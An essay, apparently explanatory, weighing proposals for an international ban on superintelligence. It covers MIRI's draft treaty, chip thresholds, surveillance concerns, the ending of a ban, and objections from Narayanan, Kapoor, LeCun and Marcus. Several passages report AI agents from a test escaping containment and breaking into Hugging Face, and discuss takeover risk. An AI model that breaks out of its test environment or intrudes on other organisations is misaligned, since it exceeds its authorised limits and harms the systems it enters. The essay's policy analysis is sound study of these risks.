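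Building frontier AI currently takes rare and expensive equipment, so it resembles a real nuclear weapon more than the bomb in Bostrom's example. A ban therefore needs cooperation between states much more than it needs police watching individuals. MIRI's draft would let people own up to 16 H100s without registering them, so inspectors would visit companies, universities and government sites rather than homes. That threshold would probably cover more than a few thousand sites, but monitoring them would reveal little about most people's lives.

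Under the draft, governments would still monitor leading researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse these powers and suggest guarding against this with narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This concern applies only if the company could control the superintelligence, which MIRI generally doubts.

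### When watching data centres is no longer enough

A good gaming computer has about a fifth of an H100's power for training, so about 80 of them would match the largest cluster the draft allows without registration. If training methods improved threefold each year, one such computer could do the work of that cluster after four years. It would take less than two years if methods improved tenfold each year, and 24 years if they improved 1.2-fold. The draft's limits include a safety margin, so the computer wouldn't necessarily be dangerous by then, but the margin would be shrinking.

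Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They want to restrict the work of several thousand researchers partly so that nobody has to monitor everyone else. If those restrictions failed, governments would have to choose between abandoning the ban and adopting something closer to Bostrom's mass surveillance. If someone published a dangerous model's weights, governments could face the same choice immediately.

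A worldwide system of control would also be harder to escape than a national one. The Allies overthrew Nazi Germany from outside, but a global tyranny would have no outside powers to overthrow it. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of an international prohibition. MIRI's draft would create an inspection agency, not a world government, and member countries would keep their own armies and laws. The danger would grow if the agency gained wider policing powers each time the ban became harder to enforce. Bostrom also warns that a national ban with a military exemption could move AI research into the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

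### A sudden jump at the end

If chips and ideas accumulate during a ban, developers could use them all at once when it ends. Suppose a three-year ban covers only large training runs. If each year the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold and methods improved threefold, the largest possible run would be about 420 times as effective by the end of the ban ((2.5 × 3)³ ≈ 422). Without a ban, AI might have advanced as far or further, but people would have learned from many intermediate models.

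Supporters of a ban have several replies:

- **Restrict the inputs too.** If governments stopped the stock of chips from growing and held improvements in methods to 1.2-fold a year, the jump would be only 1.7-fold. MIRI's draft allows both kinds of limit.
- **Lift the ban gradually.** Governments could raise the training limit tenfold at a time and test the new models before the next increase.
- **Expect less investment.** Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, so they would buy fewer if they couldn't train them.

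Lifting the ban gradually works only if governments still control the process. If a country broke the ban, its rivals might start using their stored chips immediately. A large stock of chips would also tempt governments to cheat, because they could make rapid progress before anyone stopped them. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness. Destroying the chips and the factories could give the world a decade or more of warning, but people would lose access to the AI they already use.

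### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a ban would address the wrong problem. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, since owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. On this view, people will have time to find and fix problems.

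Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous technology in few hands. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from, for example by repairing software, screening orders for dangerous DNA and giving AI agents access only to what they need. They argue that non-proliferation is fragile because one leak can defeat it, and that it concentrates power in the few organisations allowed to build AI. A single flaw could also affect everyone if most of society relied on two or three models.

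Evidence from late 2026 supports part of this argument. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis but has not caused widespread job losses, so abilities have advanced much faster than adoption. But some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, while hospitals and water companies may take years to replace vulnerable systems.

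Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may be too slow at first. Resilience is valuable with or without a ban, and it is the only protection left if a ban fails. But it is weak protection against a superintelligence that could find new attacks faster than people could defend against them.

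### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks fears of superintelligence are premature. In 2024 he compared them to a demand in 1925 for ways to control airliners that could cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that large language models are not the future of AI and that machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* likewise argues that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist," in reply to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

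Governments have banned things before anyone made them. Many countries, for example, outlawed human reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a person. Defining what the ban covers is the harder problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) complains that AI already in use has the traits the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid, which is almost the opposite of Persuasion's complaint.

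LeCun also has "zero concerns" about the recent escapes, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blames badly designed test environments and says the agents were doing what people had asked. Better containment would probably have prevented these incidents. But an agent that breaks into other companies while following instructions is still dangerous, and future agents may be harder to contain.

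The Riemann proof makes it hard to dismiss language models as systems that only seem intelligent. It doesn't show that they will lead to superintelligence, so LeCun could still be right that superintelligence requires a different design. That would weaken the case for stopping today's training runs, but it would not make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues warn that a new design might need far less computing power, so the limits they propose might not stop it.

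### Who would end the ban, and when?

A national legislature can repeal any law it has passed, even one that calls its ban permanent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the Sanders-Casar bill partly because it would ban superintelligence permanently. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says a pause of several years may be necessary, until people understand regulation and alignment much better.

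Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto an end to the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI carefully before the ban ends. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. Each extra condition makes a disaster less likely but gives a government another reason to veto ending the ban.

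Bostrom fears that a temporary ban could become permanent through repeated extensions. The officials in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group could decide to wait a little longer. A ban could also end too early if leaders suspected a secret project elsewhere and abandoned the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

The acceptable level of risk largely determines how long the ban should last. If safety research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula, people alive today should stop waiting when the risk fell to about 19%, or about 6% with the real death rate. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk unacceptable. With the same 10% annual reduction, lowering the risk from 20% to 1% would take 28 years, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 50.

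Some companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. AI's recent results in mathematics lessen the first worry but not the second. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have suggested using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help, which would take at least a generation.

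Measuring the risk would be difficult too. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe passes a safety test 80% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass five in a row about a third of the time. Aguirre wants developers to estimate the chance of failure as a number and justify it, ideally with a mathematical proof. A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis precisely. Developers might be able to state precisely that an off switch must work, but nobody has yet defined safety for a superintelligence in a form that a computer could check.
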